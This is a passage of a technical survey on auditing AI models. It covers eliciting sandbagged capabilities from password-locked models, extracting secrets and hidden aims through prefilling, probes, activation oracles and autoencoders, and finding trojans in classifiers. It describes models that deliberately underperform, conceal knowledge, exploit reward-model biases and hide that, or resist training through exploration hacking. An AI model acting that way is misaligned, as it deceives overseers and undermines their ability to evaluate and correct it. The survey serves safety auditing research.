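An instruction to underperform is an easy case, since an evaluator who can see it can delete it. The more relevant tests used models from the Elicitation Game, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues that compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning. Some of these models have an ordinary password lock. Others were made harder to unlock by further training, called circuit breaking, which changes their activations as well as their answers when the password is missing.

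For these models, the honest condition can't use the password, because an evaluator who had it would not need elicitation. Niyigaba and colleagues used the locked model for both conditions. In the honest condition, they began the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. This recovers part of the hidden performance. The table gives percent accuracy on their own tests.

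| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Selected heads off | 57.6 | 51.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
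| Selected heads, trained | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the two models with an ordinary lock, changing the heads did much better than fine-tuning. But on three of the four models, a simple prefill or five examples in the prompt did about as well as the best internal method. Only the circuit-broken instruct model clearly resisted both kinds of prompt. On that model, the trained heads beat LoRA by about 5 points, less than the variation between LoRA runs. The heads still did much better than the prefill that had helped select them, so a weak contrast can be enough to find useful heads.

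The poor fine-tuning scores do not necessarily contradict Greenblatt and colleagues, because the two papers used different demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU, the one task on which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one full solution worked on Cedar and Oak, but Niyigaba and colleagues never tried fewer than four demonstrations, so they have not shown that their method beats it.

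In the test on Cedar, switching off heads chosen by looking at the links between them gave an accuracy of 80.6%. Switching off the heads whose activations changed most gave 73.5%, so looking at the links helped. The test compared only these two ways of choosing heads, and didn't include a model fine-tuned on one demonstration.

Grafting, another internal method, patches the model's activations and seems to match fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports this result on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On models from the Elicitation Game, grafting recovered 99% of the hidden performance for Mistral 7B Instruct and 94% for the base version, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. A random direction recovered about 0%. To unlock coding ability, the method compares activations over the tokens of completions fed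 to the model. An evaluator would therefore probably need suitable completions, and could also fine-tune on them if they were correct.

### Choosing a method for an evaluation

An evaluator who has a correct demonstration should start by fine-tuning the model on it. It should come from the same test and show the whole solution, because fine-tuning on short answers is less effective and training on other tasks can fail on a model that sandbags selectively, such as Oak. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this method in the near term to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. Prompts and prefills are also easy enough to try, and they worked better than fine-tuning on a few short answers for several models in the table.

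Fine-tuning on demonstrations is less suitable for a reasoning model with its own style of thinking, which training on another model's transcripts might disrupt. It is also less suitable for tasks such as open-ended research, for which nobody may be able to write a correct answer. If people can still judge the results, reinforcement learning is the natural substitute. A model could resist it by never making a good attempt, which would leave nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

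Internal interventions are most attractive when an evaluator has no correct demonstrations and reinforcement learning also fails. Switching off attention heads is promising here because Niyigaba and colleagues tuned the method on MMLU questions and it also worked on other exams. It raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 16.5% to 60.5%. But that model had a general instruction to underperform. A model that sandbags only on the task that lacks demonstrations would behave the same on MMLU in both of the conditions being compared, so the comparison might find no useful heads.

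All these experiments also used tasks with known answers so that the results could be scored. Internal methods are therefore least tested on problems without known answers, where evaluators would especially need them. Researchers could narrow this gap by locking a model only on hard problems, giving the people trying to unlock it no demonstrations of those problems, and using the known answers only for the final score.

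Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag deliberately. They are trained to underperform but have no goal that would lead them to preserve that behavior. A model with such a goal might perform well whenever it suspects that it is in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. However, a model that has to work out when to sandbag may leave signs of this in its written reasoning or its activations. Taylor and colleagues think probes might work better on a model that represents itself as underperforming than they did on Cedar and Oak, which had only learned to imitate a weaker model.

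## Bringing out knowledge and aims that a model conceals

A model can also conceal an aim it pursues or something it knows, such as a guess about who its user is. Correct demonstrations are the best tool against sandbagging, but they don't help here because an auditor who could write them would already know the secret. The auditor has to get an answer out of the model and then decide whether to believe it.

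### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it.

| Family | Built from | Secret | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about but never says | Name the word in one guess |
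| Side constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, that the model obeys but won't decode | Reconstruct the instruction in five guesses |
| User gender | Gemma 2 9B | That the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) | Choose female or male |

The training data never state the secret word or the user's gender. The gender model, for example, learned from 500 examples whose replies all suited a user of one gender. To check that the models had learned their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave them tasks that require knowing the secret. The models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

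The auditor was a smaller language model, to imitate the position of people who have to check a system more capable than any overseer they have. It was told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it read one exchange with the model hiding the secret and, in some conditions, the output of one tool. Because the auditor couldn't ask any questions itself, the experiment largely avoids the elicitation confounder that Zhong and colleagues describe.

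The exchanges came from two sets of questions. Standard questions are ordinary requests, such as for a hint or health advice, and the replies may contain clues. Direct questions are meant to make the model reveal the secret, and it usually either does so or gives a refusal that contains no clue.

The white-box tools included the logit lens and SAEs, both applied to one middle layer. Many SAE features are active at once, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature $f$ by

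$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation at the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it fires in ordinary text. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand has its activation multiplied by 6.9, and one that fires on every second token by 0.69. This pushes features for punctuation and the like down the list.

On standard questions, both tools helped the auditor in most settings. They didn't help when applied to the original models, apart from a small effect for the side constraint, which the original Llama can already partly decode. So the useful information came from what the models had learned in fine-tuning. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of features, probably because "gold" is a better clue to a single word than "references to precious metals". Some of the gain also reflects a weak auditor,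 since a model with 4 billion parameters may need help to guess a word that is both a metal and a colour, but a stronger one shouldn't.

Black-box methods did best on direct questions. Prefilling the model's answer succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side constraint and on gender, as did a variant in which the model writes the user's next message. White-box tools also did better than asking without any added method on these two tasks, but by a smaller margin, and no method worked well on Taboo.

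How well prefilling works can depend on the wording of the opening. In tuning, ten openings for the gender model gave success rates from 45% to 88%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the side constraint, all ten reached at least 98%. Cywiński and colleagues could pick the best opening because they knew the secret. An auditor who doesn't know it can't measure the success rates, and could easily choose an opening that works no better than guessing.

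### Why the white-box tools lost on direct questions

A model can refuse to name a secret word without computing anything about it. The logit lens and SAEs can only find what is in the activations on a particular input, and Cywiński and colleagues explain that the secret is present in only a fraction of the responses to direct questions. To give a hint, the model has to use the word in its computation. It is therefore better to read a model's activations while it does something that depends on the secret than while it denies having one. Prefilling avoids this problem by making the model continue a sentence whose natural next word is the secret.

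Prefilling failed on Taboo for another reason. The model rarely refused, but it gave wrong words, such as "secret". Success rose sharply when Cywiński and colleagues combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language, which suggests that training had suppressed the English word itself. Without the prefill, the request still led to refusals.

In an earlier version of the experiment, white-box tools looked much better on Taboo. The first Taboo models were trained only on a few hundred conversations about their secret, which biased their activations towards it, so a tool could find the secret even when the model's task didn't involve it. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. After that, the tools helped little on direct Taboo questions.

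This is a problem for any study that hides something in a model by fine-tuning it briefly on narrow data. A production model learns most of what it knows alongside much other material, so an unwanted belief probably won't affect its activations on every topic. A method's success on a narrowly trained model should count for little until someone repeats it on a model with more varied training.

### Censored models as a natural test

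*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies concealment that researchers did not create for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The open Qwen3 models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about these subjects, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge.

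To build the test, the researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and had Qwen3-32B answer each five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning and 90 for testing. They then collected over 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had a different model verify them. A method scores well if the censored model's answers include more of these facts and contradict fewer.

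Almost every method improved on the models' normal behaviour. Three did so most reliably, and none of them involves reading activations:

- Sampling without the chat format. Chat models normally see markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Without these markers a model simply continues a document, and the researchers wrote one in which an unbiased assistant was about to answer the question.
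- Few-shot prompting. The prompt began with 16 other questions and truthful answers, which the censored model itself had written.
- Honesty fine-tuning. The model trained on examples in which an assistant stays honest despite a prompt that encourages deception, or admits to an earlier deception. None of the examples concerned the censored topics.

The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 73% of the facts over ten answers to each question with honesty fine-tuning, compared with 26% without it. The facts must have come from the model, since the fine-tuning examples didn't contain them.

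Casademunt and colleagues built a truthfulness vector in two ways and tuned its layer and strength, but steering with it was not among the most reliable methods. Most of the SAE features they tried only reflected the words in the text that activated them.

Another white-box method, abliteration, removes the direction for refusal from the model's weights. Casademunt and colleagues expect it would have far outperformed the other methods if they had chosen questions that the models always refuse, but they preferred questions that the models sometimes answer falsely. The best method may therefore depend on whether a model conceals things by refusing or by lying.

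The most effective methods may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with answers to random chat questions and fine-tuning on a standard set of chat data also made the models noticeably more truthful. Few-shot prompts and sampling without the chat format also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Those models were too large for the researchers to steer or fine-tune, so the results don't show how white-box methods would have compared.

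Having the model write the user's next message was one of the two best methods on the secret-keeping models, but it made the Qwen3 models less honest than doing nothing did. The auditors of the Qwen3 models also knew what the models were hiding, and the document they used for sampling without the chat format openly mentioned the censorship. An auditor with no prior suspicion couldn't write such a document, but could still use few-shot prompting.

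### Asking a model to judge its own answers

An auditor can try to detect a model's false answers instead of eliciting true ones. Casademunt and colleagues showed each censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as having the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini judge the same answers, so a model can evidently still recognise a falsehood that it states.

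Asking the model in the same conversation whether it had just said anything inaccurate worked less well. Qwen3-32B confessed to more errors it hadn't made. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its confessions were misleading.

A linear probe did nearly as well as self-judgement on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. The researchers trained it on 306 pairs of prompts and responses. Both responses in a pair make the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one follows a request for accurate information and the other a request for inaccurate information. Since the statement is identical, the probe can only learn how the request changes the activations. It still worked on censored answers, where no prompt asks for inaccuracy, which suggests that the models represent their censored claims as false.

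The probe's practical advantage is that it uses less compute than self-judgement, which often requires the model to write a long assessment of every answer. A developer could run a probe on all traffic and ask for a written judgement only when the probe flags an answer. Both methods are likely to be less accurate in practice than in this test, which left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful.

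### Activation oracles

Every new question for a probe requires a new probe. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in words. The name comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who built on a method by Pan and colleagues. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at the chosen tokens.
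2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder token per recorded activation, followed by a question, such as what the secret word is.
3. Add each activation to the oracle's residual stream at its placeholder, in an early layer.
4. Let the oracle write an answer.

The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target and must be trained to read activations. Its training tasks include answering questions about the instructions the target was following, answering yes-or-no questions about the text, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activation came from. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Oracles have improved with more data and more kinds of task.

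Oracles beat every other method on two of the three secret-keeping families, Taboo and gender, but lost to black-box prompting on the third, the side constraint. They had trained only on activations from the original models, before those models had any secret, and using them took no special preparation beyond asking the question. Both wins came on the families whose narrow training Cywiński and colleagues had to correct, so they are weaker evidence about models without that correction.

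An oracle can also infer something that the target did not. For example, if the activations record a few spellings and place names from a user's message, the oracle may conclude that the user is Irish even if the target hasn't. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%. Oracles can use the question to make up a plausible story. One oracle, asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, invented an unrelated explanation about a brand name being easy to remember.

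### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder gives a description without any question. Its first half, the verbaliser, is a copy of the target model that receives a single activation $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a text $z$. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error

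$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions.

Untrained copies write nonsense, so both halves first practise on summaries of ordinary text by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measure progress by

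$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and 1 if it is perfect. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after practice and 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

The error term does not reward plain English, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

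The descriptions still contain many false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern the text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recur at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) compared using descriptions of a model's activations with asking the model directly. Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations held information that the model couldn't report when asked.

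However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either by reading the text alone. When all the clues are in a document, an auditor can have a stronger model read it instead of decoding a weaker model's activations. This isn't possible when the model being audited is the strongest one the auditor has, or when the knowledge is stored only in the weights.

The descriptions are also less useful for explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark on a wrong option, and used the descriptions to predict whether a wrong answer would change without the mark. Scores rose early in training, then stopped improving, whatever changes they made to the method. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt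 would alter the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

Describing every token of a long transcript also takes far too much computation. Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but it works better for some secrets than others. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging hid a Taboo word, which appears mostly at the start of the model's reply. But it made it easier to find another kind of concealment, where the model invents a record after a tool fails, because signs of the invention appear throughout the passage.

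### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

A full audit is harder than guessing a secret, because the auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model organism that pursues high scores from its reward model, the system that grades answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

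An auditor may soon notice that the model puts chocolate in strange places. To win, the auditor has to find the common cause of such behaviors, which is that the model knows about these biases and exploits them.

Earlier successes at this task relied on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues found that AI agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an autoencoder and an SAE on general text only, and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could also talk to the model it was investigating.

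Agents with the autoencoder that describes activations in words could find the root cause without any training data to search. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned "known reward model biases". This autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

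The autoencoder gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. The autoencoder also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks.

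This is one of the better results for a white-box tool against a strong alternative, but the audit's design favored the autoencoder in two ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed it at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. That change is fair, but it means the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

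It is also unclear how much of the autoencoder's output came from reading activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held what the model had learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the autoencoder drew out this knowledge. Drawing it out this way is enough to find the cause, but a behavioural method might do the same by training a copy of the model to talk about itself.

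### Checking a confession

The researchers in all these experiments could check the answers because they had planted the secret or had a list of facts. A real auditor who is told that a model has a hidden aim usually can't. Prefilling makes this problem worse because it removes the model's option of saying that it has nothing to reveal. The prefilled Taboo model named wrong words without expressing doubt, and a prefilled gender model will name one gender or the other whether or not it has learned anything.

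One approach is to train models to be more honest and measure how often they confess falsely. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. The model answers correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest, then says honestly whether its answer was true. They then gave it long tasks with a hidden aim in the system prompt and strict orders not to disclose it. In one task, the hidden aim was to share the user's location with an outsider while planning a day trip.

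The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. In control runs with no hidden aim, the fine-tuned model made false admissions in only 0 to 1% of cases. This is a strong result for a behavioural method that uses no activations and whose training data did not involve hidden aims. But the aims were written in the prompt, so the result may not extend to aims trained into the weights.

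Even a 1% rate of false confessions can make most confessions false when hidden aims are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 models or runs have a hidden aim, and an interrogation gets a confession from every one. It will also draw about 999 false confessions from the others, so only about one confession in eleven is true. A confession is then a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that there is a hidden aim.

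To decide which details of a confession to trust, Li and colleagues interrogated the model ten times about each run and kept the details that came up at least five times. This recovered between 28% and 100% of the hidden aim, depending on the task. If a false detail has a 20% chance of appearing in each interrogation, independently of the others, its chance of appearing five or more times is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.033$$

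Repetition therefore filters out random errors well, but not errors that the model makes consistently, such as giving the same wrong word each time or repeating a cover story. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a cover story by giving the model a harmless false aim to admit to if pressed. On three of the four tasks, the model revealed as much of the real aim as it did without the cover story.

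Bazzani and Mossing took a similar approach to false claims in autoencoder descriptions. They added a short final round of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made such claims much more accurate. However, a judge can only check a description's claims about the text. An auditor is mostly interested in its claims about the model's thinking, and there are no known correct answers to check those against. Longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague.

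The best way to check an explanation of a model's behavior is to look for other evidence that should exist if it is true. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to champagne, and the model still replied in Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. This supported the explanation without relying on the autoencoder.

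Another check is to change the supposed belief and see whether the behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. They edited these descriptions, changing only the reward, to a penalty. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and they steered the model with the difference at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector.

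## Finding inputs that make a model fail

A developer who understands part of a model can also try to predict which inputs will make it fail. Suppose an image classifier recognises grey whales well on its test set, and the developer wants to know what could make it mistake one for a great white shark.

A developer can look for inputs that make a whale classifier fail by trial and error, editing photos of whales, running the classifier on them and keeping any edit that changes the answer. The developer only needs to be able to run the model and recognise a wrong answer, but this method can't find a failure that nobody thought of testing for. The results are usually easy to describe, for instance that the classifier makes errors on whales near a red buoy. They don't show the cause, so the developer has to guess it and test the guess with more edits.

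With gradient search, the developer doesn't have to guess what to try. A program computes how each pixel affects the shark score and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The program needs the classifier's weights to do this. The method works well on images, but the result often looks like noise, so it shows the developer that the classifier can fail but not which real photos would make it fail. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds that even a synthetic pattern that resembles an object may work through some hidden detail. Text is harder to search this way because a word can't change by a small amount.

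The third approach starts from a mechanism inside the model. The developer finds, say, a feature that the model uses for two purposes, predicts an input that would make the model confuse the two, and tests the prediction. This requires white-box access and a correct understanding of the feature, which may take months to develop. If the prediction is right, the developer has both a failure and its probable cause, and so a better idea of what to fix.

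Most published examples of the third approach date from 2019 to 2024 and involve image classifiers and one very small language model, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Baseballs, dollar signs and handwritten labels

The whale example is real. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million images through InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They arranged these on a map with similar activations close together and divided the map into cells. For each cell, a program drew an image that would produce roughly the cell's average activation. They also estimated how much an activation $\mathbf{h}$ supports a class $c$ with logit $z_c$:

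$$s_c = \mathbf{h}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,z_c$$

This calculation uses a gradient, but only to label pictures that a person then interprets.

"Activation Atlas" compared the classes grey whale and great white shark by plotting a model's activations according to how much more they supported one class than the other. One of the images on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a ball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photo of a grey whale changed the model's answer to great white shark, and a larger ball changed it to baseball. The paper also found that the model used its steam locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' air tanks.

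Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images. The patches changed the model's answer to the expected class in about two images out of five, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. Noodles were less effective at making the model label a frying pan as a wok, and the plot had placed them nearer the middle, where the difference in support between the two classes is smaller. So the plot gave some indication of an effect's strength as well as its direction.

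The researchers acknowledge that patches made by gradient search work far more reliably. They value the atlas because it revealed these failures before they knew to look for them. But they didn't try a black-box search, and a simple one might have found the baseball. The classifier has 1,000 classes, including baseball. Pasting one picture from each class onto 50 whale photos would take 50,000 runs, which is little compute for a model of this size.

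Two years later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Some respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. According to OpenAI, one responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten text can also make the model misclassify an image. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes the example of an apple that the model classified as an iPod once it had a label reading "iPod".

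These neurons explain the failure well, since the model has trouble telling a thing from its name if both activate the same neuron. But testers may not have needed the neurons to find it. Anyone who knew that CLIP can read text in images could have tried misleading labels with pen and paper. OpenAI's announcement gives no success rates for the labels and no comparison with such a tester.

Inspecting neurons can also miss things a model is able to recognise. CLIP often recognised that photos the researchers had taken came from San Francisco, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood, but the researchers couldn't find a neuron for the city. A developer who looked only for failures suggested by readable neurons would have no reason to test how CLIP handles San Francisco.

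### A failure predicted from a circuit in GPT-2

The best-documented case in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

They traced the answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before, and others use this to stop later heads from attending to the repeated name. The last group copies the remaining name to the output. If this account is right, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors, because both names would be repeats.

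Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as one about her having a good day. As a control, they inserted a similar sentence about John. The table shows the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and how often the wrong name had the higher logit.

| Text | Average lead of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
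| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (John) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient (Mary) | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would have confused the model. The prediction therefore succeeded, although the model still preferred the right name about three times out of four.

Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort, and it might not have taken much. Someone looking only at the outputs could guess that the model picks whichever name appears less often. This rule fits all three rows, since the extra mention of John leaves Mary as the rarer name and the extra mention of Mary produces a tie. The circuit also only partly explains the failure. The heads that suppress repeated names attended to Mary's second mention as well, a pattern that did not occur in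 the sentences used to work out the circuit.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the same task and model, and reports that GPT-2 is 79.7% accurate. This is much lower than the table implies, probably because the paper counts any wrong next word as an error, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. The paper uses this task because GPT-2 already gets some of the prompts right and others wrong, so it tests whether activations can explain known failures more than whether they can predict new ones.

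### An automated search for misleading objects

Carter and colleagues found their patches by studying plots. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search with a method called SNAFUE. To find everyday things that make a classifier mistake one class for another, it takes four steps:

1. Use gradients and an image generator to make ten synthetic patches that cause the mistake.
2. Record the classifier's activations for these patches and for 265,457 patches from ordinary photos.
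3. Pick the 300 ordinary patches whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the target class.
4. Paste each of them into 50 photos and keep the ten that work best.

The last step takes 15,000 runs of the classifier for each pair of classes, while trying every ordinary patch would take about 13 million. Access to activations therefore saves a lot of work, even counting the work of making the synthetic patches.

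SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks the team knew of on this type of classifier. The team then used it to search 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Many of the results are easy to describe. For example, pasting in a cat makes the classifier mistake an envelope for a carton, and pasting in young children makes it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. These mistakes probably come from the training photos. Others, such as mistaking black and white birds for killer whales, seem to come from how the classifier represents images.

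Most of the 50,000 patches that SNAFUE kept were weak, and only 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time. Patches that the researchers cut from photos of the target class did better, at 10.4%. That comparison is a little unfair to SNAFUE, because a developer learns nothing from being told that the model may mistake a photo containing a piece of carton for a carton. SNAFUE's patches were even weaker between unrelated classes. When the researchers looked for objects that would make the model mistake clothing for traffic, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

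SNAFUE doesn't rely on interpretability in the strict sense, because it never uses a description of any feature. Scrambling the feature labels wouldn't change its results. A person understands the failure only afterwards, by looking at the patches and noticing that they all show cats. In the whale and GPT-2 examples, a hypothesis about the mechanism came first.

### Planted trojans as a test of the tools

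Such tools are hard to compare on natural failures because nobody has a full list of those failures. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned an image classifier to contain 12 known failures called trojans, which are hidden rules that make a particular trigger cause a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley emoji. Four were styles that changed the whole image, such as jaguar skin. The other four were ordinary objects, so the classifier might label a photo containing a fork as a cicada.

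One study tested nine tools that make images meant to reveal what triggers a trojan in a model. For each trojan, every tool supplied ten images, and 100 people used them to choose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | How it makes images | How well people did |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Tries to reconstruct a trigger from the wrong answer | No convincing success |
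| Feature visualisation, Fourier version | Maximises the output neuron for the wrong answer, or inner neurons linked to it | No convincing success |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version, inner neurons | Maximises inner neurons linked to the wrong answer | Worse than with the output neuron |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version, output neuron | Maximises the output neuron for the wrong answer | Among the four best |
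| Adversarial patch | Adjusts a patch until it causes the wrong answer | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Do the same through an image generator | Both among the four best |
| SNAFUE | Finds ordinary patches that resemble synthetic ones | Among the four best |

The best tool led people to the right trigger an average of 49% of the time. Showing people the images from all nine tools together worked slightly better than any single tool, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the tools was generally successful on the style trojans.

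The four best tools all use gradients to search for inputs that produce the wrong answer. The tools that visualised inner neurons, which come closest to studying a mechanism, did worse. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that the neurons linked to an answer often respond to things unrelated to the trojan. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for gradient search followed by human inspection than for understanding the network first.

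In an easier test from the same paper, Casper and colleagues checked whether 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, could locate a pasted trigger in photos that already contained one. The baseline was an edge detector, which ignores the classifier. Only occlusion consistently beat it. Occlusion is a black-box method that covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Five other tools beat the edge detector modestly on average, and four of those also alter the input and observe the output. Only one of the ten tools that use gradients beat the edge detector.

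The main experiment had no such baseline, and a simple black-box search would probably have done well on the four everyday objects. The fork trojan works in about 31% of photos with a fork. Ten photos of forks would therefore contain at least one mistake about 97% of the time:

$$1 - 0.69^{10} \approx 0.976$$

A tester could run ten photos of each of 10,000 common objects through the classifier, for a total of 100,000 runs, and look for objects that produce an absurd answer more than once. This wouldn't find the styles unless the tester also had a list of styles to try.

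### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues had also planted four secret trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find these four by any means and to beat the 49% record on the other 12. Yun's team set a new record with an improved image generator. Five entries tried to identify the secret triggers. Two got all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two got three, and the one that used SNAFUE got only the spoon.

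Nicolson's TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, relies on interpretability in the strict sense. It turns the name of a concept, such as "carrot", into a direction in the classifier's activations, then uses the gradient to measure how strongly that direction affects the wrong answer. Scrambling the names would make the method fail. But the other perfect entry, a generator from Yun's team, uses no named concepts, so the contest doesn't show that the names were necessary.

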